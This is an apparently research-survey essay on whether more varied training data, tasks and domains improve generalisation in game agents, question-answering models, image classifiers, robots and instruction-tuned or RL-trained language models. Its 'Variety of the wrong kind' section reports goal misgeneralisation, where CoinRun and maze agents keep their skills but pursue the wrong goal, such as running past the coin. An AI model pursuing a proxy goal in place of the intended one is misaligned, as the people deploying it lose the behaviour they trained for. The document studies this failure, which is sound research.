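The mixture has a better average than any single source. Its five sources average 16.0 when used alone, and spreading the same number of examples over all five added 4.7 points. Models trained on the test sets' own data average 36.1, so mixing the sources closed a bit less than a quarter of the gap between 16.0 and 36.1.

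In four of the five columns, however, some single source did better than the mixture. The exception is ComQA, where the mixture scored 30.9 and the best single source 28.6. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so a difference of that size might be chance. A developer who could pick the best source for each test set would average 21.1. The best sources were mostly the ones you would expect. TriviaQA with web snippets was the best single source for all three sets that use web snippets, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, was best for DROP. This is close to what the coverage view predicts. Mixing sources protects a developer who doesn't know which of them will resemble the new domain, but it usually doesn't beat the source that resembles it most.

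Adding examples from the same sources helped less than adding new sources. When Talmor and Berant enlarged the mixture from 75,000 examples to 375,000 without adding a source, the average rose by only 1.9 points, to 22.5. This fits the bound by Muandet and colleagues, in which extra examples from old domains do not change one of the error terms.

TriviaQA pairs its questions with passages from Google snippets, Bing snippets and Wikipedia, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of the text. A model trained on the Google version answered 60.7% of that version's test questions exactly. A model trained on the same questions with Wikipedia passages answered 48.4% of them, so the 12-point drop comes from the change in passage source alone. Training on all three versions raised the score to 67.7%, but it also tripled the number of examples, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

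A larger BERT trained on SQuAD scored 66.3 F1 on paragraphs containing one of Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, and the same network trained on the five-source mixture scored 73.1. The second model had not been trained on misleading sentences, so this result is more encouraging than the retraining experiment, in which a model learned to handle only the kind it was trained on. But again, the mixture was several times larger than SQuAD.

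These systems are long obsolete, but a similar pattern appears in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026), an experiment on teams of cooperating language models. A team tuned on a mix of six domains scored close to teams tuned on each domain separately, with the same total number of examples. However, the six domains included every domain used in the test.

### Video games

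Games allow a cleaner experiment because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. In CoinRun, the game that Mandi and colleagues later used, the character starts at the left of each level, and the only reward is a coin at the far right. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level each time it played. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed with a small network and with a deeper one.

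| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Small network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

The deeper network completed nearly all of its training levels when trained on 100 of them but failed on a third of new ones, compared with fewer than 2% when it trained on unlimited levels. Training time was the same, so the variety of levels caused the improvement. This is about as close as the field has come to the experiment the GPT-2 paper would have needed.

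The small network gained much less from extra levels. Even when trained on 16,000, it did worse on new levels than the deeper network did after training on 2,000. So narrow training was not the only cause of poor generalisation, and the benefit of variety depended heavily on the network. Cobbe and colleagues also got better results with only 500 training levels when they added variety in other ways, such as covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles or occasionally replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one.

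The number of training levels agents need to do well on new ones differs between games. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 87.5% of new ones, and they needed 128,000 to reach 99%. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many of the games, adding levels eventually improved scores on the training levels too, which rarely happens with labelled photos. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones.

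They also tried the opposite extreme, in which the agent always met the same levels in the same order, roughly as in the Atari games researchers had long used for testing. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Each game's test levels come from the same program as its training levels, so by the usual definition each game is a single domain, and its levels are small sub-domains from a common pool. The result is therefore strong evidence about new levels of CoinRun but weak evidence about a different game, or even about CoinRun with one of its regular patterns changed.

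### Variety of the wrong kind

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 varied levels of the game CoinRun, many more than an agent needs to master new levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

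The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. To find out what the agents were pursuing, they made the wall at the end of a level permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, so it was not heading for the wall either.

Success rates can hide this behaviour, because an agent running right will often bump into the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Training had never required the agent to tell where the coin was. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the internal state of an agent trained in this way and found signs that it did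 not represent the coin at all.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets in which some levels had randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, was enough to improve the agents' behaviour greatly, and larger shares improved it more. The other 98,000 levels varied the platforms, monsters and scenery, but always had the coin at the right-hand end.

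The cow and camel example suggests why so few levels sufficed. There, the animal's shape was wrong 10% of the time, so the background had to be wrong fairly often before shape became the better guide. Going to the coin is never wrong, so once going right fails even occasionally, the coin is the better guide and the agent benefits from learning to recognise it.

Occasional failures of a shortcut during training don't always stop a system from relying on it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agents still used location as a guide, and they stopped only when the region became quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner loses very little when the cheese is close by. If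 so, the effect of exceptions depends on how much the learner loses in each one, as well as on how many there are.

Removing one coincidence from the training environment can also leave another in place. In a different version of the maze, the target was always a yellow line, but its position was random, so agents could not rely on location. When they later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. The agents had no way to tell from training whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, and a person might not have guessed correctly either.

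The 2% result is consistent with two explanations, breadth and coverage. A little variety in training may have changed what the agent pursued across an unlimited supply of new levels, or the agent may have done well with randomly placed coins because its training had come to include them. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the coin's position in one way during training and in another during testing, for example by training with coins in the right half of the level and testing with coins in the left half.

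These experiments also don't show how common the problem is, because researchers designed most of them to produce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) acknowledges this about many of its own examples and calls for measurements of how often a feature that stays fixed in training causes failures once it varies.

### Photographs

The experimenters knew the misleading feature in the games because they had put it there. But nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to compare whole collections of photographs.

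In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models that do well on ordinary photos usually do well on unfamiliar ones too, so the researchers checked whether each model did better on unfamiliar photos than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. Most techniques designed for robustness, such as training on artificially corrupted pictures, gave no such advantage on natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse collections, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and unfamiliar photos. Because size and diversity increased together, the result can't separate their effects.

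CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions, lost far less accuracy on unfamiliar photos than earlier models had. It differed from them in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces). To separate the effect of language from that of the data, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photos and trained a CLIP-style model on the photos and captions. They concluded that the more diverse pictures were the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

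The work by Fang and colleagues is the best evidence from photographs that narrow data is at fault, because it rules out the obvious alternative explanations one at a time. It doesn't establish what "diverse" means. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six different collections from the web and on mixtures of them. Each collection made models robust to some changes but not others. Mixing collections did not reliably produce a better model, and tended to dilute the robustness of the best single collection. Similarly, MultiQA's mixture did not reliably do better than its best single dataset. The work by Fang and colleagues also doesn't settle whether CLIP can handle unfamiliar pictures or had simply trained on similar ones. Others have tested this by removing look-alikes from the training data.

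Many algorithms are designed to make better use of data from several domains than ordinary training does, for example by looking for features that predict the label equally well in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such algorithms in DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. One dataset contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, so a model can be trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. When the researchers tuned every method with equal care, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about a point on average.

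All the methods had the same training domains, so this result can't show whether the domains helped, although critics of breadth sometimes cite it. It does make it less likely that a better algorithm can make up for having only three or four domains. With so few, many accidental features will also be consistent across all of them.

Later methods improved on the DomainBed scores, largely by starting from models like CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images by how well the pretrained model already matched each one to its correct label. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but all the methods struggled with the rest. Much of the apparent progress on new domains therefore seems to come from the breadth of the original pretraining, and it stops where that pretraining taught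 the model little.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robot data is expensive to collect because a person usually has to guide the arm through each demonstration. A lab with a fixed budget has to choose between recording many demonstrations in one room and a few in each of many rooms.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials with real robots. Performance in new rooms and with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of training rooms and objects, so each doubling removed about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall from perfect performance. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Using these findings, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for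 robots to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks in new places with new objects.

This separates the effect of variety from that of quantity better than the photographic studies, and variety clearly matters more. But lighting, furniture, table height and background all change together in a new room, so we can't tell from the curves which of these the robots had been relying on. The tasks were also short, and the robot and its camera stayed the same.

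Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported a similar trend for longer household jobs in *π0.5* (2025). Its robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robot did better as the number of training homes rose, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained with data from the test homes. The model had also learned from web pictures and other kinds of robots' data, which contributed a good deal, so 100 homes alone would probably not have been enough. The company ran these tests on its own product.

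### How far narrowness is to blame

The controlled experiments support the GPT-2 suspicion as it applies to domains. With the task and the amount of training held fixed, game agents, question-answering models and robots did better in new domains when their training sources were more varied. The size of the effect differed widely, as variety removed nearly all the failures in CoinRun but less than a quarter of the shortfall in MultiQA.

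One reason for the difference is that CoinRun used thousands of training levels, while MultiQA used five training datasets. Another is that the same program generated CoinRun's old and new levels, whereas different teams wrote the reading tests and used different kinds of question. No number of CoinRun levels would have prepared an agent for a coin outside its usual place, because the program never put one there. Adding domains helps to the extent that the new domain could have come from the same distribution as the training domains.

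A training set can therefore be narrow in one respect and broad in others, so developers can't measure its narrowness by counting sources. The agents that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, but those levels were narrow in the one respect that mattered. When developers know which feature is misleading, a small amount of data in which that feature no longer predicts the right answer can help more than a large amount in which it still does. When they don't know, it is reasonable to collect data from many independent sources, since each new source might break a coincidence that nobody had noticed. This fails when all the sources share the same habit, as with photos of school buses, which nearly always show the bus the right way up even if they come from a thousand photographers.

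## Do more training tasks help on tasks never trained on?

An agent playing a new CoinRun level and a tumour detector used at a new hospital are still doing the tasks they were trained on. Radford and colleagues hoped for systems that could also do tasks they weren't trained on. They argued that each dataset counts as one training example. If so, training on ten tasks should help little with an eleventh, but training on hundreds or thousands should help a lot. Several teams have since built collections of tasks large enough to test this.

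### Putting the task into words

An ordinary classifier can't attempt a new task, because its outputs stand for the answers to the old one. Instruction tuning avoids this problem by turning every dataset into text. A developer takes a film review labelled "positive", adds the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", and trains the model to write "positive". A translation dataset becomes a series of requests to translate a sentence, each followed by the translation. Because the model answers every task in words, a user can describe an unfamiliar task and the model can at least try it.

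McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) used an early form of this idea in *The Natural Language Decathlon*. They phrased ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and judging sentiment, as questions about a passage, and trained a single network, MQAN, on all ten. This collection, decaNLP, was the ten-task project that Radford and colleagues counted. McCann and colleagues report that training on even these ten tasks let MQAN do some text classification it had not been trained for.

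Three years later, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied the method to a much larger language model, one from Google with 137 billion parameters. They tuned it on 62 datasets and called the result FLAN. To vary the wording, they wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one.

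A test of new tasks needs a strict rule about what counts as new. If developers train a model on one translation dataset and test it on another, only the domain has changed. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and tested each cluster with a model they had not tuned on any of its datasets. They also left out closely related datasets. For example, when they tested inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they excluded datasets about whether two sentences mean the same thing. The rule covered only the tuning, though, and the web text used in pretraining may have contained demonstrations of any of these tasks.

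### From ten tasks to thousands

FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, on 20 of 25 datasets in this test when neither model had solved examples in its input. However, Wei and colleagues used separate examples to choose the best template for each dataset. FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks when the instructions in its tuning data were removed, leaving only inputs and outputs, or replaced with the name of the dataset.

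To see whether the number of tasks mattered, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with almost every cluster they added, though sentiment analysis contributed little, and it had not levelled off at seven. Each new cluster also added more examples, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from more tasks or more data.

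Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models. Tuning improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, leaving them less able to do other tasks.

Results from T0, another model from 2021, make that seem less like a general rule. Its developers tuned T5, a Google language model, on 38 datasets with several wordings each. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists its scores on 11 datasets from types of task it wasn't trained on. The version with 11 billion parameters averaged 60.8%, slightly more than the 59.0% of GPT-3, which is 16 times as large.

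Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, came much closer to the numbers in the counting argument. Their 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a written definition and examples. Wang and colleagues held out 12 types for testing and removed every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. They tuned T5 on these and called the result Tk-Instruct. The table shows scores on 119 held-out English tasks, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Every model had the task's definition and two solved examples in its input.

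| System | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a solved example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, no instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 tuned by OpenAI) | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Training on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between untuned T5 and the T5 trained on the test tasks. In MultiQA, mixing sources closed less than a quarter of a similar gap, even though only the domain was new. T0 started from the same kind of model and had also trained on dozens of datasets, but it barely beat copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions were too unlike the short prompts T0 had trained on. If so, some of T0's earlier success on new tasks depended on familiar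 wording.

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks, using a T5 with 3 billion parameters. The score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping after 64 per task. This answers the objection to FLAN's curve, because the improvement came from the extra tasks and not just the extra data.

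The logarithm also means that each added task contributes less than the one before. If going from 378 tasks to 756 adds some number of points, gaining that many again takes another 756 tasks. A larger model could make up for fewer tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks, and a smaller T5 scored 48.0 after training on all 757. Both scored far higher than the untuned 11-billion-parameter model, so this kind of tuning doesn't always hurt small models. The solved examples in the input may have made the tasks easier for them than for the small versions of FLAN.

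Google went further with Flan-PaLM, a tuned version of its PaLM model. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, Flan-PaLM was tuned on 1,836 tasks and outperformed untuned PaLM by 9.4% on average. The tuning also included worked reasoning, so the number of tasks isn't the only possible cause of the improvement.

By 2026 the number of tasks was hardly a constraint. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a program that turned ordinary pretraining documents into about 1.08 billion instructions, using 4.3 million different templates. Ten times as many documents yielded only about 1.7 times as many templates, so variety grew much more slowly than volume. Each template is also probably not a task in Radford and colleagues' sense. Task counts depend heavily on what is counted as one task. For example, Jang and colleagues describe T0 as trained on more than 300 tasks because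 they count every wording separately.

The counting argument was right that more tasks would help, but it seems to have overestimated how many were needed. FLAN could already do new tasks after training on about 60 datasets, not hundreds or thousands. A defender could reasonably reply that FLAN's pretraining text contained many more tasks, but then the number of datasets is a poor measure of how many tasks a model has trained on.

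### When a few extra tasks do harm

Before instruction tuning became common, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) added a multitask stage before this fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 4.8 million examples from 46 datasets, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each target dataset.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also varied the number of datasets in the multitask stage. With fewer than about 15, the extra stage made the model worse on four of five target datasets. Beyond a point between 10 and 25, depending on the target, it made the model better, and scores kept rising as they added datasets. They conclude that earlier multitask projects had disappointing results because they used only a dozen or so datasets. This is the same explanation that follows from the counting argument, and the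 experiment provides some evidence for it.

However, all five target datasets were part of the multitask training from the start, so this threshold doesn't concern new tasks. The evidence about new tasks is more limited. On two held-out datasets, models already trained on 34 or 40 others needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. On four other held-out tasks, the larger RoBERTa always gained from the multitask stage, while the smaller one gained on two and lost slightly on two. The benefit also required mixing several tasks in each training step, and training on the datasets one after another gave worse results.

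A more recent experiment on language models that solve hacking challenges found a similar pattern. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% of one set of challenges before tuning, 58.2% after tuning on a tenth of the available training challenges, and 73.6% after tuning on all of them. But the initial fall is small, and the full training set contained ten times as much data as well as more challenges.

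Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *ExT5*, tested which tasks harm each other. They chose eight families of language task, such as summarisation and commonsense reasoning, and fine-tuned T5 on every pair. They compared each family's score in each pair with its score when trained alone, which gave 56 comparisons. Adding the second family lowered the score in 21 of them when the amount of data from the family being scored was held fixed, and in 38 when the amount of computation was held fixed. Summarisation lowered the other families' scores the most, by 6.9% on average, while commonsense reasoning raised them by 4.7%.

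Aribandi and colleagues conclude that adding many varied tasks to pretraining works better than searching for the best combination. They mixed different sets of tasks into T5's original pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. Ordinary pretraining scored 76.1. Adding 48 tasks from the four most helpful task families gave 76.4, random sets of 55 tasks averaged 77.0, and all 107 of their tasks gave 79.9.

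Some of that rise may come from training on SuperGLUE itself, because the 107 tasks included its datasets and larger random sets would usually contain more of them. But a model pretrained without SuperGLUE in the mixture still needed fewer pretraining steps than ordinary T5 to learn SuperGLUE. The difference between fine-tuning and pretraining is also smaller than the results for pairs of task families suggest. Although pairs often did harm, the whole collection helped at either stage. When Aribandi and colleagues added all 107 tasks after pretraining, the SuperGLUE score rose to 78.1.

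### One well-chosen task against three hundred

Jang and colleagues report the result that counts most against the claim that the number of training tasks matters. They started from the 3-billion-parameter T5 that T0 is based on and trained 296 specialist models, each on one training dataset with one prompt wording. They then tested each model on the 11 held-out datasets used to test T0. The best one had trained only on Cosmos QA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. It averaged 54.6%, compared with 51.4% for the T0 of the same size.

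Jang and colleagues chose this specialist for its score on the same 11 test datasets. A developer facing a new task would have no such scores. Only 7 of the 296 specialists beat T0, so one picked at random would have been worse about 98% of the time. The highest of 296 scores is also likely to be partly luck. A better check is the specialist's performance on 13 further tasks that played no part in the choice. It averaged 48.1% on these, against 46.8% for T0, but did better than T0 on only six.

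The scores on individual datasets suggest why the Cosmos QA specialist won the original comparison. Three of the 11 datasets involve choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation or story, which is close to the task in Cosmos QA. The specialist had therefore trained on a similar kind of reasoning, although the test data were new. It beat T0 by an average of 14 points on those three datasets, while T0 was ahead by an average of one point on the other eight. A specialist trained to summarise dialogues showed the reverse pattern, with the best average on eight writing tasks (44.8, compared with T0's 38.0) but a score more than nine points below T0's on the original 11 datasets.

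Jang and colleagues also tested a way of choosing a specialist that needs no answers from the new task. They took 32 of the task's inputs, found the most similar examples in the training data, and used the specialist most often associated with those examples. This scored 53.5% on the 11 datasets, still above T0, but only 32.6 on the writing tasks, well below T0. Choosing the best specialist for each dataset after seeing the results would have given 63.4%, so a better selection method could improve scores substantially.

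These results refute the claim that more training tasks always make a better model. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that training on many tasks is a good policy when nobody knows what the model will have to do. MultiQA's mixture of reading datasets was also a good choice in that situation.

### Dividing a fixed amount of data

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, tested whether a fixed number of training examples, such as a million, should come from a few tasks or many. They used a task simple enough to control completely. The network receives a rule and a string of letters, and has to apply the rule at the first place it fits. Given the rule "replace ab with q" and the string "cabbage", it should output "cqbage".

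Researchers trained small networks from scratch on a million examples, changing only the number of different rules. With fewer than 300 rules, the networks never learned to apply new ones, even though each rule came with more than 3,000 examples. With 1,000 or more they always did, and the change was abrupt, at around 400. The amount of data stayed the same, so the improvement came from the number of rules. The networks succeeded even when there were so many rules that each had only a handful of examples.

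The kinds of training rules mattered as well as the number. Networks that trained only on rules about strings with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", scored zero on ordinary strings. Adding rules about repeated patterns didn't help, but adding a third kind, about mirrored patterns, did. The variety of the training strings mattered too. In one test, the letters to replace could occur up to 20 times in a string. Networks trained on 1,000 rules got 41% right if those letters had occurred only once in each training string, and 94% if the training strings had covered the whole range.

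It is debatable whether a new rule is a new task. Each rule is a different mapping from strings to strings, which fits the usual definition. But the network receives the rule as part of its input, so one procedure, replacing one string with another, works for every rule. The experiment shows how many rules a network must be trained on before it learns that procedure instead of memorising cases. It isn't evidence that the network could then do a task that needs a different procedure, such as sorting the letters alphabetically.

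*From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) extends the work to a practical problem, reporting that models became better at writing programs when their instruction data covered more than programming. This is closer to transfer between tasks that a person would call different.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, make a similar claim about reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on ten optimisation problems, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). The reward depended on both whether each solution was valid and how good it was. They then tested the model on five benchmarks that contain no such problems, covering logic, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions.

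| Training | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.4 |
| Travelling salesman only (best of six set-ups) | 52.9 |
| 3 problems | 53.0 |
| 5 problems | 52.9 |
| 7 problems | 53.1 |
| 10 problems | 53.6 |
| Mathematics only | 53.9 |

Training on ten problems scored 0.6 points higher than training on three, with 3.3 times less data for each problem. Li and colleagues call this "a striking finding" and conclude that "task diversity drives generalization more than data quantity", but they report no repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance. Changing the order of the training examples, from shuffled to a repeated progression from easy to hard, moved the ten-problem score by one point. Training on a single problem gave most of the benefit, and training on mathematics alone gave slightly more than training on all ten, though two of the five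 benchmarks are mathematical.

The experiment also doesn't show whether diversity or quantity of data matters more, because nobody trained a model on more data from the same three problems. Another result suggests that the training method mattered far more than the number of problems. When the model was trained to imitate 10,000 written solutions, split evenly across the same ten problems, its average on the five benchmarks fell to 38.4.

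### Teaching a task or bringing it out

Most of these models had trained on a great deal of ordinary text before being tuned on tasks, so the tuning may have taught them new abilities or only brought out abilities they already had. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tuning as "eliciting" the ability to follow instructions on new tasks. On this view, more tuning tasks help mainly by making the model more likely to recognise what a user is asking for, as the hint "TL;DR:" did for GPT-2.

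Several of the results fit this explanation. FLAN improved most on tasks that people naturally express as instructions. It beat the untuned version on only three of seven tasks that amounted to completing a sentence or paragraph, which pretraining had already trained the model to do. On sentiment analysis and some other tasks, an untuned model with a few solved examples in its input often did about as well as FLAN did with none. The Cosmos QA specialist's results are also easier to explain this way, since training on multiple-choice questions about everyday life can't have taught it much of what it needed for 24 other datasets. A model that Aribandi and colleagues pretrained only on labelled tasks, with no ordinary text, did very badly.

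In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, scores on unseen tasks rose logarithmically with the number of training tasks and were still rising at 757. This is harder to explain if tuning teaches only the general habit of following instructions, because a few dozen tasks should then be enough. Someone who favours elicitation could answer that different tasks bring out different abilities, so a larger collection brings out more of them. That answer is close to the coverage view, because the benefit would then depend on whether the collection includes a task similar enough to the new one.

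Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that tuning on many tasks can work without elicitation, because their networks began with random parameters and had no earlier abilities to bring out. They also tuned Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word. After training on few instructions, it could handle only cases with nothing to replace, but it learned the full procedure when the instructions were more varied. This suggests that varied tuning can also teach a pretrained model new abilities, though Llama 2 may already have known both steps and only needed to learn how to combine them.

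To separate the two readings, researchers would have to control the pretraining as well as the tuning. They could pretrain two models, one of them on text with every example of translation removed, and tune both on the same large collection of other tasks. If only the model pretrained with translation examples could then translate, the tuning would have drawn on an ability learned in pretraining. If both could, the tuning would have taught something more general. Removing every example from web text is barely possible, as the French left in GPT-2's training data showed.

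Generated tasks make such control practical. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes a design in which 30 small models train on between 1 and 16 simple mathematical tasks, with four related tasks held out. One of the held-out tasks is finding a number's predecessor. Some additional models train without the tasks most like it, finding the successor and subtracting. Another trains on 16 tasks for twice as long, so it practises each task as much as a model trained on eight. If models trained on more tasks still did better at finding predecessors under both controls, neither closely related tasks nor differences in practice per task could explain the improvement.

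## Does reinforcement learning in one domain carry over to others?

Instruction tuning gives a model correct answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Suppose it writes eight solutions to a maths problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each solution's score with that average. It makes the two successes more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the six failures less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

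Developers started with mathematics and code because public sources supply plenty of problems and a computer can easily check the answers, either by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a program against a set of tests. Amodei forecasts that ability will generalise as developers add more kinds of task. He assumes that practice in one domain helps in others, and several teams have now measured whether it does.

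### From mathematics to logic puzzles

Most open research on this kind of training trained and tested models only on mathematics and code. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's output or working out its input without running it. For most problems, a program could compare the final answer with a reference answer. Science answers can be worded in too many ways for that, so a small language model judged whether they agreed with the reference.

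Researchers trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, in its versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. They trained one more copy of each version on all six sets together. At both sizes, scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the training included the domain being tested.

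Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5 had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those abilities. It had seen far fewer logic puzzles, so it had to learn that skill during reinforcement learning, which required training on logic puzzles. If so, success in mathematics after training on tables is weak evidence of generalisation, because the model already had the ability.

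Some domains may have needed their own data partly because their tests were harder. Within mathematics and code, the easier tests gained readily from training in other domains, while the harder ones gained much less. The tests with the lowest starting scores, which included the ARC-AGI puzzles and a simulation test, gained almost nothing. But the familiar domains also tended to have the easier tests, so this experiment can't separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty.

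Giving models many attempts at each problem helps a little to distinguish old abilities from new ones. If training only makes a model find solutions it could already produce, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. On a set of contest maths problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model did catch up with a version trained on all of Guru, at 64 attempts per problem. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, training extended what both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models could solve. These results fit the pretraining explanation. But the original 32-billion-parameter model never caught up on the maths problems, so the domain alone doesn't determine whether training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one.

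The copies trained on all six domains did about as well on each test as the copies trained only on that test's domain, and sometimes better, so the domains hardly interfered with each other. We can't conclude that breadth helped, because the mixed set contained the same 3,000 problems from the target domain plus 15,000 others. The researchers also kept the version of each model with the best average over 13 tests, which may have understated how well the single-domain copies could do in their own domains.

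Training on the full Guru collection produced the largest gains on the kinds of problems that other training sets lacked. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 on new zebra puzzles, while three rivals trained mainly on mathematics or science scored at most 1.0. On two tests outside the six domains, it scored 35.8 and 18.6, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 of General Reasoner, one of the narrower rivals. The 32-billion-parameter version matched its best rival on one of these two tests and beat it by more than five points on the other. The models differed in more than the breadth of their training, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

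Training on a narrower range of difficulty in one domain could also hurt performance in others. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier maths problems from the training data, the score on one set of contest problems rose from 52.1 to 58.4, but the score on a fairly easy programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1. The score on a harder programming test barely changed, so the drop was on simple tasks that the model could already do.

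### Pictures

Training on pictures produced more serious losses. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, divided visual tasks into six categories:

- reading charts and documents;
- science and mathematics diagrams;
- spatial reasoning and actions;
- recognising things and knowing about them;
- locating, counting and searching for objects;
- writing captions and following instructions.

They trained two models that accept pictures, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, on 100,000 examples from one category at a time. They also trained each model on 100,000 examples mixed from all six categories, which avoids the difference in the amount of data that weakens the Guru comparison.

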